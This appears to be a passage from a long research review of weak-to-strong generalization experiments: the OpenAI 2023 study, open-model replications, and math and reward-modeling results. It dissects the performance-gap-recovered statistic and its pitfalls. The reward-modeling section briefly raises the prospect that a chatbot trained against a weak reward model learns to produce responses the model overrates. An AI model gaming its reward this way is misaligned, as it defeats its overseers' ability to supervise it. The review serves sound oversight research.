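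The word "vanished" is best reserved for *no absolute gain*, meaning that the student does no better than its supervisor on a task where the ceiling is well above both the supervisor and chance. Even then, the measured gain needs an error estimate. With 1,000 questions and models that disagree on 30% of them, a measured gain of zero is compatible with a true gain of about 3 points, or a PGR of 9% when the gap is 38 points. Anyone who claims that a gain has vanished should state how large a gain the test could have missed.

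*Low PGR with a real gain* means that the student reliably outperforms its supervisor but remains far below the ceiling. The weak labels helped, but much less than true labels would have.

A student that scores lower after training than before has lost accuracy, whether or not it beats its supervisor. This can happen with or without a real gain, so the student needs a separate comparison with the untrained model given the best available prompt.

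When the *ceiling is near chance*, even true labels hardly help the large model. The task may be too hard for it, or the training recipe may be unsuitable, so a poor student result is not evidence about the quality of the weak labels. PGR is meaningless here, whatever its value.

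## What happens on text classification?

Even the smallest supervisors in OpenAI's 2023 study helped on text classification. When GPT-4 trained on their labels, it typically recovered about a quarter of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, although the figure is about half in another passage of the study. Later tests with open models also showed gains, some very small.

### Plain finetuning in the 2023 study

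Burns and colleagues paired supervisors and students of many sizes. The supervisors used between about a ten-millionth and a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, so the widest pairing spans seven orders of magnitude. In what they call naive finetuning, the student trains on the weak labels with cross-entropy loss alone.

Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every pairing. PGR was above 20% even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. It rose with both supervisor size and student size.

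These two trends affect the gain in percentage points differently, because that gain is the PGR multiplied by the gap. A larger student usually has a higher ceiling, which widens the gap, so if the PGR also rises, the gain must grow. For example, suppose a supervisor scores 60% (all numbers here are invented). A student with a ceiling of 75% and a PGR of 20% gains 3 points, while a larger student with a ceiling of 90% and a PGR of 25% gains 7.5 points.

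The 2023 trend in PGR shows that students of small supervisors recover a smaller share of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the ceiling. They may still gain as many points as students of large supervisors, because the gap is wider when the supervisor is smaller.

The trend with student size is the more encouraging one for very small supervisors. On text classification, PGR did not fall as students grew, although it did on chess. A fall would be expected if larger students used their extra capacity to reproduce a small model's mistakes.

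### A quarter or a half?

The best-known result of the 2023 study, stated in its introduction, is that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when it trains on labels from a GPT-2-level model. A later passage reports a median PGR of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Both figures are for plain finetuning on the text datasets, and Burns and colleagues kept both in the peer-reviewed 2024 version.

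One possible explanation is that "GPT-2-level" and "smallest" refer to different models. If the GPT-2-level supervisor is a size or two above the smallest, a higher PGR is what the trend with supervisor size would predict. But both passages also say that the confidence loss raises PGR to nearly 80%, which suggests that they describe the same pair. (This isn't conclusive, because two supervisors could differ under plain finetuning and still end up at about the same PGR with the confidence loss.)

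The two passages might also summarize the datasets differently. The later one gives a median over datasets, while the introduction uses only the word "typically", which could refer to a mean, a representative dataset or a PGR calculated from median accuracies. Differences in when training stopped probably don't explain the whole discrepancy. For wide gaps between supervisor and student, stopping at the best point according to the true labels added about 15 points of PGR, which would raise 25% to 40%.

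For the smallest supervisors, 25% is the safer figure to quote because the passage specifies the pair of models and the statistic. It also fits the study's more general statement that PGR stays above 20% with very weak supervisors. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a PGR of 25% puts the student at 67.5% and a PGR of 50% puts it at 75%, so the student improves on its supervisor in both cases.

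### The spread across 22 datasets

With the smallest supervisor, GPT-4's median PGR over 22 datasets was 25%. It therefore recovered about a quarter of the gap or more on at least 11 datasets, so the gains can have collapsed on at most 11. On the rest, the gain may have been smaller, zero or negative.

Burns and colleagues plot each dataset in its own panel, with its own accuracy axis. The axes give a rough idea of where the weakest models started:

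| Lowest mark on the accuracy axis | Number of datasets |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 55% | 5 |
| 60% | 7 |
| 70% | 1 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 84% | 1 |

Chance accuracy is 50% on every dataset. No supervisor scored below the bottom of its panel's axis, which can be somewhat lower than the lowest mark. The lowest point in a panel may belong to a student, so the supervisors may all have scored higher. On the ten datasets whose lowest mark is 60% or more, the smallest supervisor was probably clearly above chance. Near-chance supervisors are most likely on the seven datasets whose axes reach down to 50%, and possible on the five whose lowest mark is 55%.

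The smallest supervisor labeled some text classification datasets fairly well and was perhaps close to guessing on others. A single median combines both kinds of dataset.

The upper ends of the axes differ just as much. One panel runs from 50% to 70%, so even GPT-4 trained on true labels can't have scored far above 70% on that dataset. In another, the tick marks run only from 80% to 90%. If the gap there is about 10 points, a PGR of 25% is a gain of only 2.5 points.

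Some curves fail to rise with student size for reasons unrelated to weak labels. Burns and colleagues mention datasets with inverse scaling even under true labels, where larger models do worse after finetuning than smaller ones. On those datasets the ceiling levels off or falls, so no supervisor could keep the student's performance rising with size.

On many other datasets, students trained with the confidence loss came close to the ceiling even with the smallest supervisors. The labels must have contained enough information for the student to identify the right task, or the student's pretrained knowledge must have made up for what was missing. A lack of usable information in the labels is therefore unlikely to explain any poor results from plain finetuning on these datasets.

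It would be useful to know whether the gains were smallest on the datasets where the supervisors were near chance. If so, inaccurate labels would explain the collapse on text. But because the dataset names are hidden, nobody could link such a result to known shortcuts like the one in BoolQ.

### Five labeled examples in a prompt

Burns and colleagues also put the weak labels in the students' prompts instead of finetuning the students on them. For each of seven tasks, they wrote a short instruction and added five examples with the supervisor's labels. For SciQ, they told the student it would see a science question and an answer, and asked for a 1 if the answer was correct and a 0 otherwise. The other tasks were CosmosQA and QuAIL, which test reading comprehension; Social IQa, which covers social situations; and three sets of moral judgments (Deontology, Justice and Virtue).

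Prompts with weak labels worked worse than prompts with true labels, though they improved when the labels came from better supervisors. Small students did poorly with either kind of prompt. For the largest students, a prompt with five weak labels did at least as well as plain finetuning on weak labels, but finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both.

The prompts worked surprisingly well given that they contained only five labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, two of the five are wrong on average. At 52%, the average is 2.4, and the examples give almost no information about which answers are correct. But the student also gets the instruction, which describes the task regardless of the labels. A large model that can follow it may hardly need the examples. Finetuning has to convey the same task through the weak labels, and finetuning on an entire dataset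 of them did no better than the prompt.

This makes the text results harder to interpret as evidence about supervision. On these seven tasks, the knowledge was evidently easy to elicit from the largest models in several ways. Burns and colleagues point out that the pretraining data very likely contained science questions similar to those in SciQ. They conjecture that such overlap helps prompting more than finetuning, and warn that it could make their results too optimistic in general. A weak supervisor may have a much easier job when the student has already seen similar questions.

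### A half-billion-parameter supervisor

EleutherAI repeated the text experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5-0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It used the 22 datasets of the 2023 study, with SciQ counted twice (with and without its supporting passages), and two others, for a total of 25. It set aside OpenBookQA and three of the ethics sets because every model was nearly perfect on them. PGR was positive on each of the other 21.

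If the student were equally likely to end up above or below its supervisor, it would win 21 out of 21 comparisons about once in two million tries. The two versions of SciQ are not independent, and some of the other datasets may not be either, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt. The count doesn't measure the size of the gains, and EleutherAI reports that results varied strongly from dataset to dataset.

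EleutherAI measured ROC AUC, so a positive PGR with a near-chance supervisor doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. Its default training included the confidence loss, but that probably doesn't explain the positive results, because it did only slightly better than plain cross-entropy.

Datasets with the same name can be much harder in one study than in another, which makes results difficult to compare across studies. Qwen1.5-0.5B was nearly perfect on four datasets, and OpenAI's smallest models were probably of a similar size. If they had also been nearly perfect on four datasets, four of the 2023 panels should have axes that start in the nineties, but none starts above 84%. The two groups probably prepared the data differently.

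EleutherAI tried several modifications to ordinary weak-to-strong training and found none that reliably helped. It suggests that the ordinary method may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That doesn't seem to hold for GPT-4, because the confidence loss substantially improved its results in 2023.

### GPT-2 itself as the supervisor

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, used the real GPT-2, with the smallest version as the supervisor and the three larger ones as students. They tested these models on four of the five datasets in OpenAI's released code: BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity (product reviews to classify as positive or negative).

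The training differed considerably from the 2023 recipe. The language models stayed unchanged, and only classification heads on top of them were trained. Each student had 100 heads and used the weighted average of their outputs as its prediction. It learned from the weak labels with a reversed form of the usual loss. The student's training was repeated with ten random initializations.

On all four datasets, every student had a lower cross-entropy loss on the true test labels than its supervisor, and the loss fell further as the student grew. Student accuracy did not fall as the student grew on SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity, but Mulgund and Pabbaraju do not claim this for BoolQ.

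A student can have a lower loss than its supervisor without getting more answers right, just by being less confident in the same mistakes. Suppose the true answer is "no", the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6. Both are wrong, but the loss falls from −log 0.1, about 2.3, to −log 0.4, about 0.9. For a small supervisor that is often wrong, this could account for much of the improvement in loss.

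Mulgund and Pabbaraju's purpose was to test a theorem about the size of the gain. The *misfit* is a measure of how far the student's probabilities remain from the weak labels after training. Under certain assumptions,

supervisor's loss − student's loss ≥ misfit

up to a small error. The inequality makes no assumption about how good the supervisor is, so in principle it covers a near-chance one. But it promises nothing when the labels are constant, because a student that matches them exactly has a misfit of zero. The authors say themselves that the theorem does not guarantee a significant gain for every weak model.

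In the GPT-2 experiments, both the misfit and the gain in loss grew with the student's size, but the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. The theorem assumes that the student could represent the true answers perfectly, and these students couldn't, because their heads had a considerable loss even with true labels. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured the losses against the predictions of the best strong model instead of the true labels, the results agreed much better with the theorem.

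They also report lower accuracies than the 2023 study, partly because they trained only the heads. On a subset of the 2023 text datasets, Burns and colleagues found that a head trained on true labels averaged 72%, against 82% when they finetuned the whole model. The GPT-2 experiments therefore test how much a small supervisor can help a student that can't adjust its own representations, which is in some respects a harder test than the usual one. The test is also much narrower, because the largest student has only twelve times as many parameters as the supervisor.

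*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) also uses supervisors and students from the GPT-2 series, but with two preference datasets. As in the 2023 text results, student accuracy rose as either the supervisor or the student became more capable. With the reversed losses that the paper favors, students matched or beat their supervisors in 10 of 12 settings.

### Positive PGR with very small gains

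Newer open models make it possible to see exact scores. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests text classification with supervisors of half a billion and one billion parameters. It compares eight ways of training the student and averages three runs of each. For the first method it lists, the results are:

| Supervisor | Student | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling | Absolute gain | PGR |
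|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.34% | 67.69% | 70.78% | 1.35 points | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (second test) | Qwen2.5-7B | 67.71% | 68.61% | 69.42% | 0.90 points | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.74% | 70.23% | 71.33% | 0.49 points | 31% |

The PGRs match or exceed the 2023 median for the smallest supervisor. But the Llama student's gain is only about one more correct answer in 200 questions. Its accuracy varied by only 0.04 points between runs, so the gain is not an accident of one training run, but it is too small to matter for most purposes.

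Weak-to-strong training had almost nothing to recover because, even with true labels, the large models were only 1.6 to 4.4 points better than the small ones. The gap may be small because the task is hard for both, because the data shifts between training and testing, or because the small models are already about as good as this kind of finetuning gets. Whatever the reason, the small gains don't show that the supervisors' labels were uninformative.

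When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, PGR also exaggerates failures. The worst of the eight methods left the Llama student at 66.29%, about 3.5 points below its supervisor, for a PGR of −218%. In the second Qwen test, the same method left the student 4.5 points below its supervisor, for a PGR of −263%. The best method had a PGR of 86% in the first Qwen test and 44% with the Llama models. So with the same pair of models, the training method determined whether the student finished close to the ceiling or well below its supervisor.

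### Does size or accuracy predict a collapse?

Supervisor size can't explain why the 2023 results differ so much between datasets, because the same series of models labeled all 22. The smallest supervisor had the same number of parameters and the same compute gap with GPT-4 on each. Something about the task must account for the differences. Supervisor accuracy is an obvious candidate, since the same model is more accurate on some datasets than on others.

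The 2024 co-supervised learning experiments offer some direct evidence about the effect of accuracy, because they varied the accuracy of an image classifier while keeping its size fixed. But part of the fall in PGR that they found results from how PGR is calculated. A cleaner analysis would compare supervisors by the student's final accuracy or by its gain in percentage points.

Even a supervisor that is clearly better than chance can be of little use to its student. On OpenAI's reward-modeling task, the accuracy axis is marked from 60% to 72%, so even the weakest models were probably well above the 50% expected from guessing. But PGR was only about 10%, less than half the text-classification median for the smallest supervisor.

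The gain in points depends at least as much on the ceiling as on the supervisor's accuracy. In the table above, a supervisor at 66.3% led to a gain of 1.35 points, with a ceiling of 70.8%. In the Bayesian study of 2024, the supervisor was only slightly more accurate, at about 68.6%, but the ceiling was 89.8% and one student gained almost 9 points. The PGRs, 30% and 42%, are much closer to each other than the gains are. The studies used different methods and data, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it shows that supervisor accuracy is a poor guide to the gain unless the ceiling is also known.

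Which questions the supervisor gets right may also matter. A student that starts at 60% accuracy could reach 75% by training on labels that are only 70% accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes such gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that the supervisor and student each know things the other doesn't. To test this, the paper checks whether the similarity of the two models' answers before weak-to-strong training predicts the student's gain, using 12 pairs of models on 15 of the 2023 tasks.

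On this view, two supervisors with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much they help the student, because a correct answer could add much more on a question the student doesn't already find easy. The supervisors in these experiments have one to three billion parameters and aren't near chance accuracy, so whether the idea extends to the smallest supervisors is an open question. A supervisor with 52% accuracy provides at most a faint signal, and similarity measured on its answers might mostly reflect its biases.

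An experiment could separate the effect of size from that of accuracy by comparing a fully trained small supervisor with a larger one whose training was stopped at the same accuracy. If GPT-4-class students learned equally well from both, parameter count would matter only through its effect on accuracy. If they learned better from one, the difference would have to come from the kind of mistakes each supervisor makes. Until someone runs this experiment with near-chance supervisors, accuracy on the task is a better warning sign than parameter count, but only when considered alongside the ceiling and the student's score before training.

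## What happens when the supervisor must produce the answer itself?

Random guessing is right 50% of the time on balanced yes-or-no questions, but almost never when the supervisor has to name a chess move or solve a math problem. In a position with 30 legal moves and one best move, a random choice is right about 3% of the time. A supervisor can therefore do much better than guessing and still give a specific wrong answer on most examples.

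Labels like these could still be useful. Suppose the supervisor picks the best of k legal moves with probability a, and its errors fall evenly on the other k − 1. The best move is then the most common label as long as

a > (1 − a) / (k − 1), which simplifies to a > 1/k

If a supervisor picks the best of 30 possible moves 10% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, each of the other moves gets about 3% of the labels. A student that could average over many similar positions would then learn to play the best move. But real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. If the supervisor wrongly captures a piece in 15% of such positions, the capture becomes the most common label, and the student learns to capture.

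Having many possible answers also makes it harder for the student to correct its supervisor. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is automatically right. In chess it has usually just found a different wrong move. If the student repeats a share c of the supervisor's correct answers and a share w of its wrong ones, its accuracy is

a · c + (1 − a) · (1 − w) · r

where r is how often the student is right when it rejects a wrong answer. On yes-or-no questions r is 1. Take a chess supervisor with 10% accuracy and a student that repeats 80% of its correct moves and 40% of its wrong ones. If r is 5%, the student scores 8% + 2.7% = 10.7%. It has rejected most of the supervisor's errors and gained less than one point.

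### Chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues used puzzles from the chess website Lichess. The model reads the moves of a game up to the puzzle position and must write the best next move, such as "Qxc1+" (the queen captures on c1 and gives check). They finetuned each supervisor on 50,000 puzzles with the correct moves. The supervisor then labeled another 50,000 with its most likely move, and the student trained on those labels. The test set had 5,000 further puzzles.

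In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and accuracy stayed flat as the students grew. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student. Of the 2023 results, chess with the smallest supervisors comes closest to a real disappearance of the gain, because larger models did much better when they trained on the correct moves.

For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on text classification it rose. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because larger students have higher ceilings, which makes the same gain a smaller share of the gap. But the accuracy curves also bend downward, and Burns and colleagues suspect that the largest students may do worse than smaller ones.

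Larger students agreed less often with their supervisors, as they did on text. With the smallest supervisors, this did not visibly improve accuracy, so the larger students probably replaced many of their supervisors' wrong moves with different wrong moves.

### Worse than no training

Some students of much weaker supervisors scored below their own zero-shot baseline. This baseline is unusually strong in chess because the pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, written in the same notation as the puzzles. A large model that continues the game therefore predicts what a good club player would do, which is often the best move. Finetuning on weak labels trains it to predict what a small model would do instead.

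A related experiment suggests that having the supervisor label only the puzzles it could solve would help, but only up to a point. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on easy puzzles labeled with the correct moves and tested them on all difficulties. Even training on the easiest puzzles, rated 800 or lower, raised average accuracy above the zero-shot score. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, however, the models did no better than zero-shot, and sometimes slightly worse. The ratings measure how hard people find the whole puzzle, while the models only had to find the first move. So even a small supervisor that made no mistakes on easy puzzles might teach a large student nothing about hard ones.

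### Bootstrapping, step by step

Since plain finetuning worked better across small gaps in chess, Burns and colleagues tried to replace one big jump with several small ones. This is *bootstrapping*, and in their experiments it had three steps:

1. The small supervisor labels 50,000 puzzles, and a somewhat larger model trains on the labels.
2. That model labels 50,000 new puzzles, and a still larger model trains on those.
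3. The second intermediate model labels another 50,000 new puzzles, and the final student trains on them.

Only the first supervisor trains on correct moves. The new puzzles at each step matter because a model that has already trained on a puzzle's weak label may just repeat that label.

An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose the supervisor scores 10%, the two intermediate models have ceilings of 30% and 50%, and the final student has a ceiling of 70%. If training the student directly on the supervisor's labels gives a PGR of 5%, the student scores 13%. If each step through the intermediate models gives a PGR of 40%, the two intermediate models score 18% and 31%, and the student scores 46%. This is optimistic because it assumes PGR stays at 40% even as the gaps widen. The first intermediate model scores 18% rather than its ceiling of 30%, so the next model trains on worse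 labels than a supervisor of that size would normally give.

In the experiments, bootstrapping raised PGR substantially, especially for the largest students. Accuracy also kept rising with student size, instead of flattening as it had without bootstrapping. But some bootstrapped students may still have fallen below the zero-shot scores. Burns and colleagues compare both methods with those scores, and their warning that some students fell below them is not limited to plain finetuning.

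In preliminary tests on other tasks, bootstrapping improved text classification only slightly and reward modeling not at all. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising because PGR on those tasks rose or stayed about the same as the gap widened, so smaller steps had no obvious advantage. Bootstrapping seems to address the particular way plain finetuning fails on chess, and it needs a series of intermediate models and a supply of new questions.

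### From bare answers to worked solutions

A chess label is one move. For a math problem the supervisor can write out a whole solution, and the student then learns from every token of it. Its loss on a solution of T tokens is

−[ log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T) ]

where each probability depends on the question and the tokens before it. In a solution of 300 tokens with a three-token answer, the answer makes up 1% of what the student is learning to reproduce. The solution can thus teach the student a good deal even if the answer is wrong.

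*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), an early experiment of this kind, followed the 2023 design closely, with Llama2-7b as the supervisor and Llama2-70b as the student. The supervisor, with seven billion parameters, was large compared with the 2023 study's smallest models and already had some ability to solve the problems.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, compared worked solutions with bare answers. Their supervisors had seven or eight billion parameters. On the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, the results were:

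| Form of the labels | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 7% |
| Bare answers | 14.6% | 13.6% | 30.9% | −6% |

They conclude that students need the reasoning steps, since these let a student check each step and learn how to break a problem down. That is plausible, but these numbers are weak support for it. The student gained about five questions with worked solutions and lost about 13 with bare answers, and either change could be chance. What the table does show is that bare answers produced no gain across a gap of 16 points, much like the moves of the smallest chess supervisors. (The paper also reports a loss with bare answers on MATH, a set of competition problems. But the supervisor and ceiling scores there are identical to those for GSM8K, and the printed PGR doesn't follow from them, so that result is best ignored.)

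### How weak were the supervisors behind the 94% figure?

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more optimistic result. Students trained on the solutions of much weaker models recovered close to 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that reach the correct answer. That takes a lot of computing time, and copying a small model's solutions was up to 25 times faster.

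The supervisors were small Qwen2.5 models that had already gone through reinforcement learning on math problems. Each wrote one solution per question, and the student trained on these solutions. On 500 test problems from MATH, the scores were:

| Supervisor | Student | Supervisor's score | Student before training | Trained on all solutions | Trained on correct solutions only | Student after reinforcement learning |
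|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2% | 60.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% | 80.2% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.0% | 60.2% | 71.2% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-14B | 59.0% | 62.2% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 80.6% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-32B | 59.0% | 60.4% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The 94% figure comes from the second row, which uses only correct solutions. The supervisor in that row was weak in the sense of being small, with 1.5 billion parameters, but it scored far above chance on this test and only about one point below the untrained student.

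Correct answers were also used both to train the supervisor with reinforcement learning and then to select which of its solutions the student would see. The questions for both stages came from MATH's training data, so the supervisor may have labeled problems it had already trained on. In the 2023 design, by contrast, the supervisor labels only new examples, and the wrong labels are kept.

The first row of the table is the one closest to a tiny supervisor. When the half-billion-parameter model's solutions went to the student unfiltered, the student fell from 60.2% to 52.0%. That is too large a drop to blame on the choice of 500 test questions, though it comes from a single training run. The paper's measure of recovery nevertheless credits this student with 41%, because it works like PGR and counts from the supervisor's score:

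(52.0 − 32.2) / (80.2 − 32.2) = 41%

Counting from the student's own starting point gives the opposite result:

(52.0 − 60.2) / (80.2 − 60.2) = −41%

For the 94% result the choice of starting point hardly matters, because the supervisor and the untrained student had almost the same score.

Removing the wrong solutions turned the loss into a gain of 9 points, so even a half-billion-parameter model can write solutions that are useful for training. But someone has to know the correct answers to tell which solutions are wrong.

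The last two rows resemble the flat curves in chess. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, the 32-billion-parameter student did no better on MATH than the 14-billion-parameter student, although its ceiling was slightly higher. The resemblance is limited, since the larger student averaged three to four points higher across the paper's five tests.

### What did the students copy?

The students could have learned the supervisor's answers, its reasoning or just its way of writing. To separate these, Yuan and colleagues trained students only on solutions with wrong final answers. With the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, the 7-billion-parameter student rose from 60.2% to 70.2% on MATH, almost as high as with all solutions. This gain can't have come from copying correct answers. They write that training on wrong solutions beat training on all solutions on the five-test average, but their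 table shows 43.8% for wrong solutions and 45.6% for all solutions. They did not report this test for the half-billion-parameter supervisor, whose wrong solutions may well differ in kind.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that a supervisor's structured, step-by-step reasoning matters more than its size or accuracy. The student of the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor trained with reinforcement learning reached 71.2% on MATH, compared with 67.2% for the student of a 32-billion-parameter supervisor trained without it. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of structured reasoning, however, because reinforcement learning on correct answers may have changed the supervisors in other ways.

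Students learned to write longer solutions. According to the conference submission of *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, the 7-billion-parameter student's average response grew from 883 tokens to 1,546, longer than the 1,122 tokens it averaged after reinforcement learning.

Some of the improvement may be even more superficial. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, the untrained student scored 14%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it often failed to answer in the required form. After training on the half-billion-parameter supervisor's solutions, it scored 29%, about what it would get if it had learned only to pick one of the options. The measured recovery is 86%, even though the student did worse than its supervisor, because the student trained with reinforcement learning did slightly worse still.

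One worked example in the submission shows how hard it is to tell reasoning from text that only looks like reasoning. The problem asks for the last digit of a large sum. The supervisor sets up the correct sum, 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰, but gets the last digit of 5¹⁰ wrong and answers 0. The student gives the correct answer, 5, but adds the wrong numbers, 1¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ + … + 10¹⁰. Its sum has the right last digit only because it includes 1¹⁰ instead of 11¹⁰, and both end in 1. The paper describes the student as keeping the supervisor's structure while fixing the arithmetic. In fact, the student copied the layout of a careful solution and made a new reasoning mistake, and its answer was still scored as a success.

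### Supervisors that are usually wrong

All of these math supervisors solved some problems, but a few were wrong most of the time. Shi and colleagues used a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters that solved only 11.4% of their 500 MATH test problems. A student with 67 billion parameters, trained on the supervisor's unfiltered solutions, reached 16.8%, and the ceiling was 19.6%. The student therefore solved 27 more problems than its supervisor, for a PGR of 66%. Their tables include scores only for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling, so the student's gain over the untrained model is unknown.

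Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't rule out a gain when the labels are worked solutions. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model was right almost three times as often on MATH, yet its unfiltered solutions made the student worse. The two experiments used different models and students, but one likely reason for the different results is that the Qwen student could already solve 60% of the problems before training, so its accuracy had much further to fall.

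The math results don't contradict the chess results either. The largest gap between supervisor and student in the table above is 21-fold in parameters, while the largest in the chess experiments was a factor of millions in compute. Chess students also did well when the gap was small. A math experiment comparable to those with the smallest chess supervisors would need a supervisor that can barely solve any of the problems, a far larger student, and no filtering of solutions against correct answers.

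## What happens in reward modeling and preference learning?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots, a reward model scores the chatbot's responses in place of a person, and training reinforces the responses with high scores. Burns and colleagues studied only the reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Plain finetuning of reward models on weak labels did poorly with both large and tiny supervisors.

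### One score per response

A reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of a score for every token. It reads the conversation with one response and scores it, then does the same with the other response. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the second response is better:

q = σ(r₂ − r₁)

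If the scores are 0.7 and 1.2, the difference is 0.5 and q is 0.62. When the supervisor does the scoring, q is the soft weak label for that pair.

The student scores the same two responses, and its predicted probability is σ(d), where d is the difference between the scores. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in text classification, and its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − q. Training therefore moves σ(d) toward the label q.

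If a supervisor gives every response the same score, its score difference is zero on every pair, so every label is σ(0) = 0.5. The derivative becomes σ(d) − 0.5, which is zero only when d = 0, so training pushes the student to score both responses in every pair equally. If the student could tell good responses from bad ones before training, scoring them differently would now raise its loss. The same happens if the supervisor's scores depend on the conversation but not on the response, because both responses in a pair still get the same score.

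A degenerate supervisor in text classification can label every example "yes", but the only constant label a reward model can give is 0.5. It scores each response separately, so swapping the two responses changes the label from q to 1 − q, and these are equal only when q is 0.5.

A faint signal from the supervisor is easier to preserve in reward modeling than in text classification. In classification, a supervisor's probabilities can rank examples usefully but all fall on the same side of 0.5, so every example gets the same predicted class. In reward modeling, accuracy depends only on which of the two responses scores higher. If every label were between 0.49 and 0.51 but on the correct side of 0.5, a student that matched the labels exactly would rank every pair correctly.

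But soft labels near 0.5 barely train the student. Suppose the supervisor scores one response 0.01 higher than the other. The soft label is 0.5025, and for a student that starts at d = 0 the derivative is only 0.0025 in size. Hardening the label to 1 increases the derivative 200-fold, to 0.5. If the difference in scores was an accident of the supervisor's training, the student now learns an arbitrary preference at full strength. If it came from a cue, such as a slightly higher score for longer responses, every hard label teaches the student that the longer response is better.

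### About 10% of a small gap

The comparisons in the 2023 experiments came from several datasets that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The supervisors trained on half of the comparisons and labeled the other half. With plain finetuning, students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute.

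In chess, by contrast, PGR could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small. Reward modeling improved much less as the gap narrowed, so the small size of the GPT-2-level models is unlikely to be the main reason for its low scores.

Burns and colleagues show the reward-modeling accuracies only in graphs, on an axis from 60% to 72%. If the weakest supervisors were near the bottom of that axis and the best ceilings near the top, the widest gap was about 10 points. A PGR of 10% would then be a gain of about one point, or one more correctly ranked pair in every hundred. On a text dataset with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 90%, the same PGR would be a gain of three points.

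The three panels of the study's overview graph don't compare quite the same thing. In the text and chess panels, GPT-4 is the student of a GPT-2-level supervisor, but in the reward modeling panel, the student is a GPT-3.5-level model. The ceiling model in that panel also had an extra training step.

Burns and colleagues conclude from these results, and from the remaining gaps on the other tasks, that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people. The evidence supports this for the accuracy of reward models. But they didn't train a chatbot against the students' scores, and they list as an open question whether a reward model learned from weak labels would remain reliable under such training. A chatbot could learn to write the kind of response that the reward model overrates.

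### Training on the responses without the preferences

The extra step is a round of ordinary language modeling. Before it sees any weak labels, the student trains to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate responses. This training doesn't use people's preferences and includes even the responses they ranked last, so in principle the student doesn't learn from it which responses are better. The step is meant to make the features that matter for the task more prominent in the student's representations. Burns and colleagues point to an earlier case in which a language model trained on online reviews came to represent whether a review was positive or negative without being given labels.

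This step raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. It also improved models trained on true labels, so PGR was measured against a ceiling model that had the same step. With the old ceiling, some of the apparent recovery would have come from a better starting model. The supervisors didn't have the step in the main comparison, but the students' PGR still improved in a further experiment where they did.

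Burns and colleagues acknowledge that people or stronger models may have written some of the responses, so the student could have learned from the text itself what a better response looks like. Collecting responses only from weaker models would remove this advantage, but they left that for later work.

They also measured the effect of stopping training when the student's accuracy on true labels was highest. When the gap between supervisor and student is large, accuracy often peaks well before the end of the single pass over the data. Stopping at the peak added around 5 points of PGR on its own. Combined with training on the responses, it brought PGR to about 30 to 40%, which is competitive with the results on text and chess. With a 10-point accuracy gap, that PGR would be a gain of three or four points.

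Choosing this stopping point requires true labels, so the 30 to 40% only indicates what a better stopping rule might achieve. Without true labels, adding 10 to 20 points to the usual 10% gives a PGR of about 20 to 30%. Wen and colleagues' best result from tuning earlier methods on chat preferences was in the same range, with a PGR of 0.23, although their AI agents later reached a much higher PGR.

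### GPT-2 and OPT as supervisors

Experiments on public data use supervisors of known size. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used the real GPT-2 models. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used OPT-125M, an open model from another series that is about the size of the smallest GPT-2. The supervisors in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* are around ten times larger.

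Some studies report *pair agreement*, which is how often a model ranks two existing responses in the same order as the dataset's preference labels. Others evaluate new responses written by the trained student.

| Study | Supervisors | Largest student in the main experiments | Weak labels | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, reward modeling | GPT-2, four sizes | OPT-6.7B | Soft | Pair agreement |
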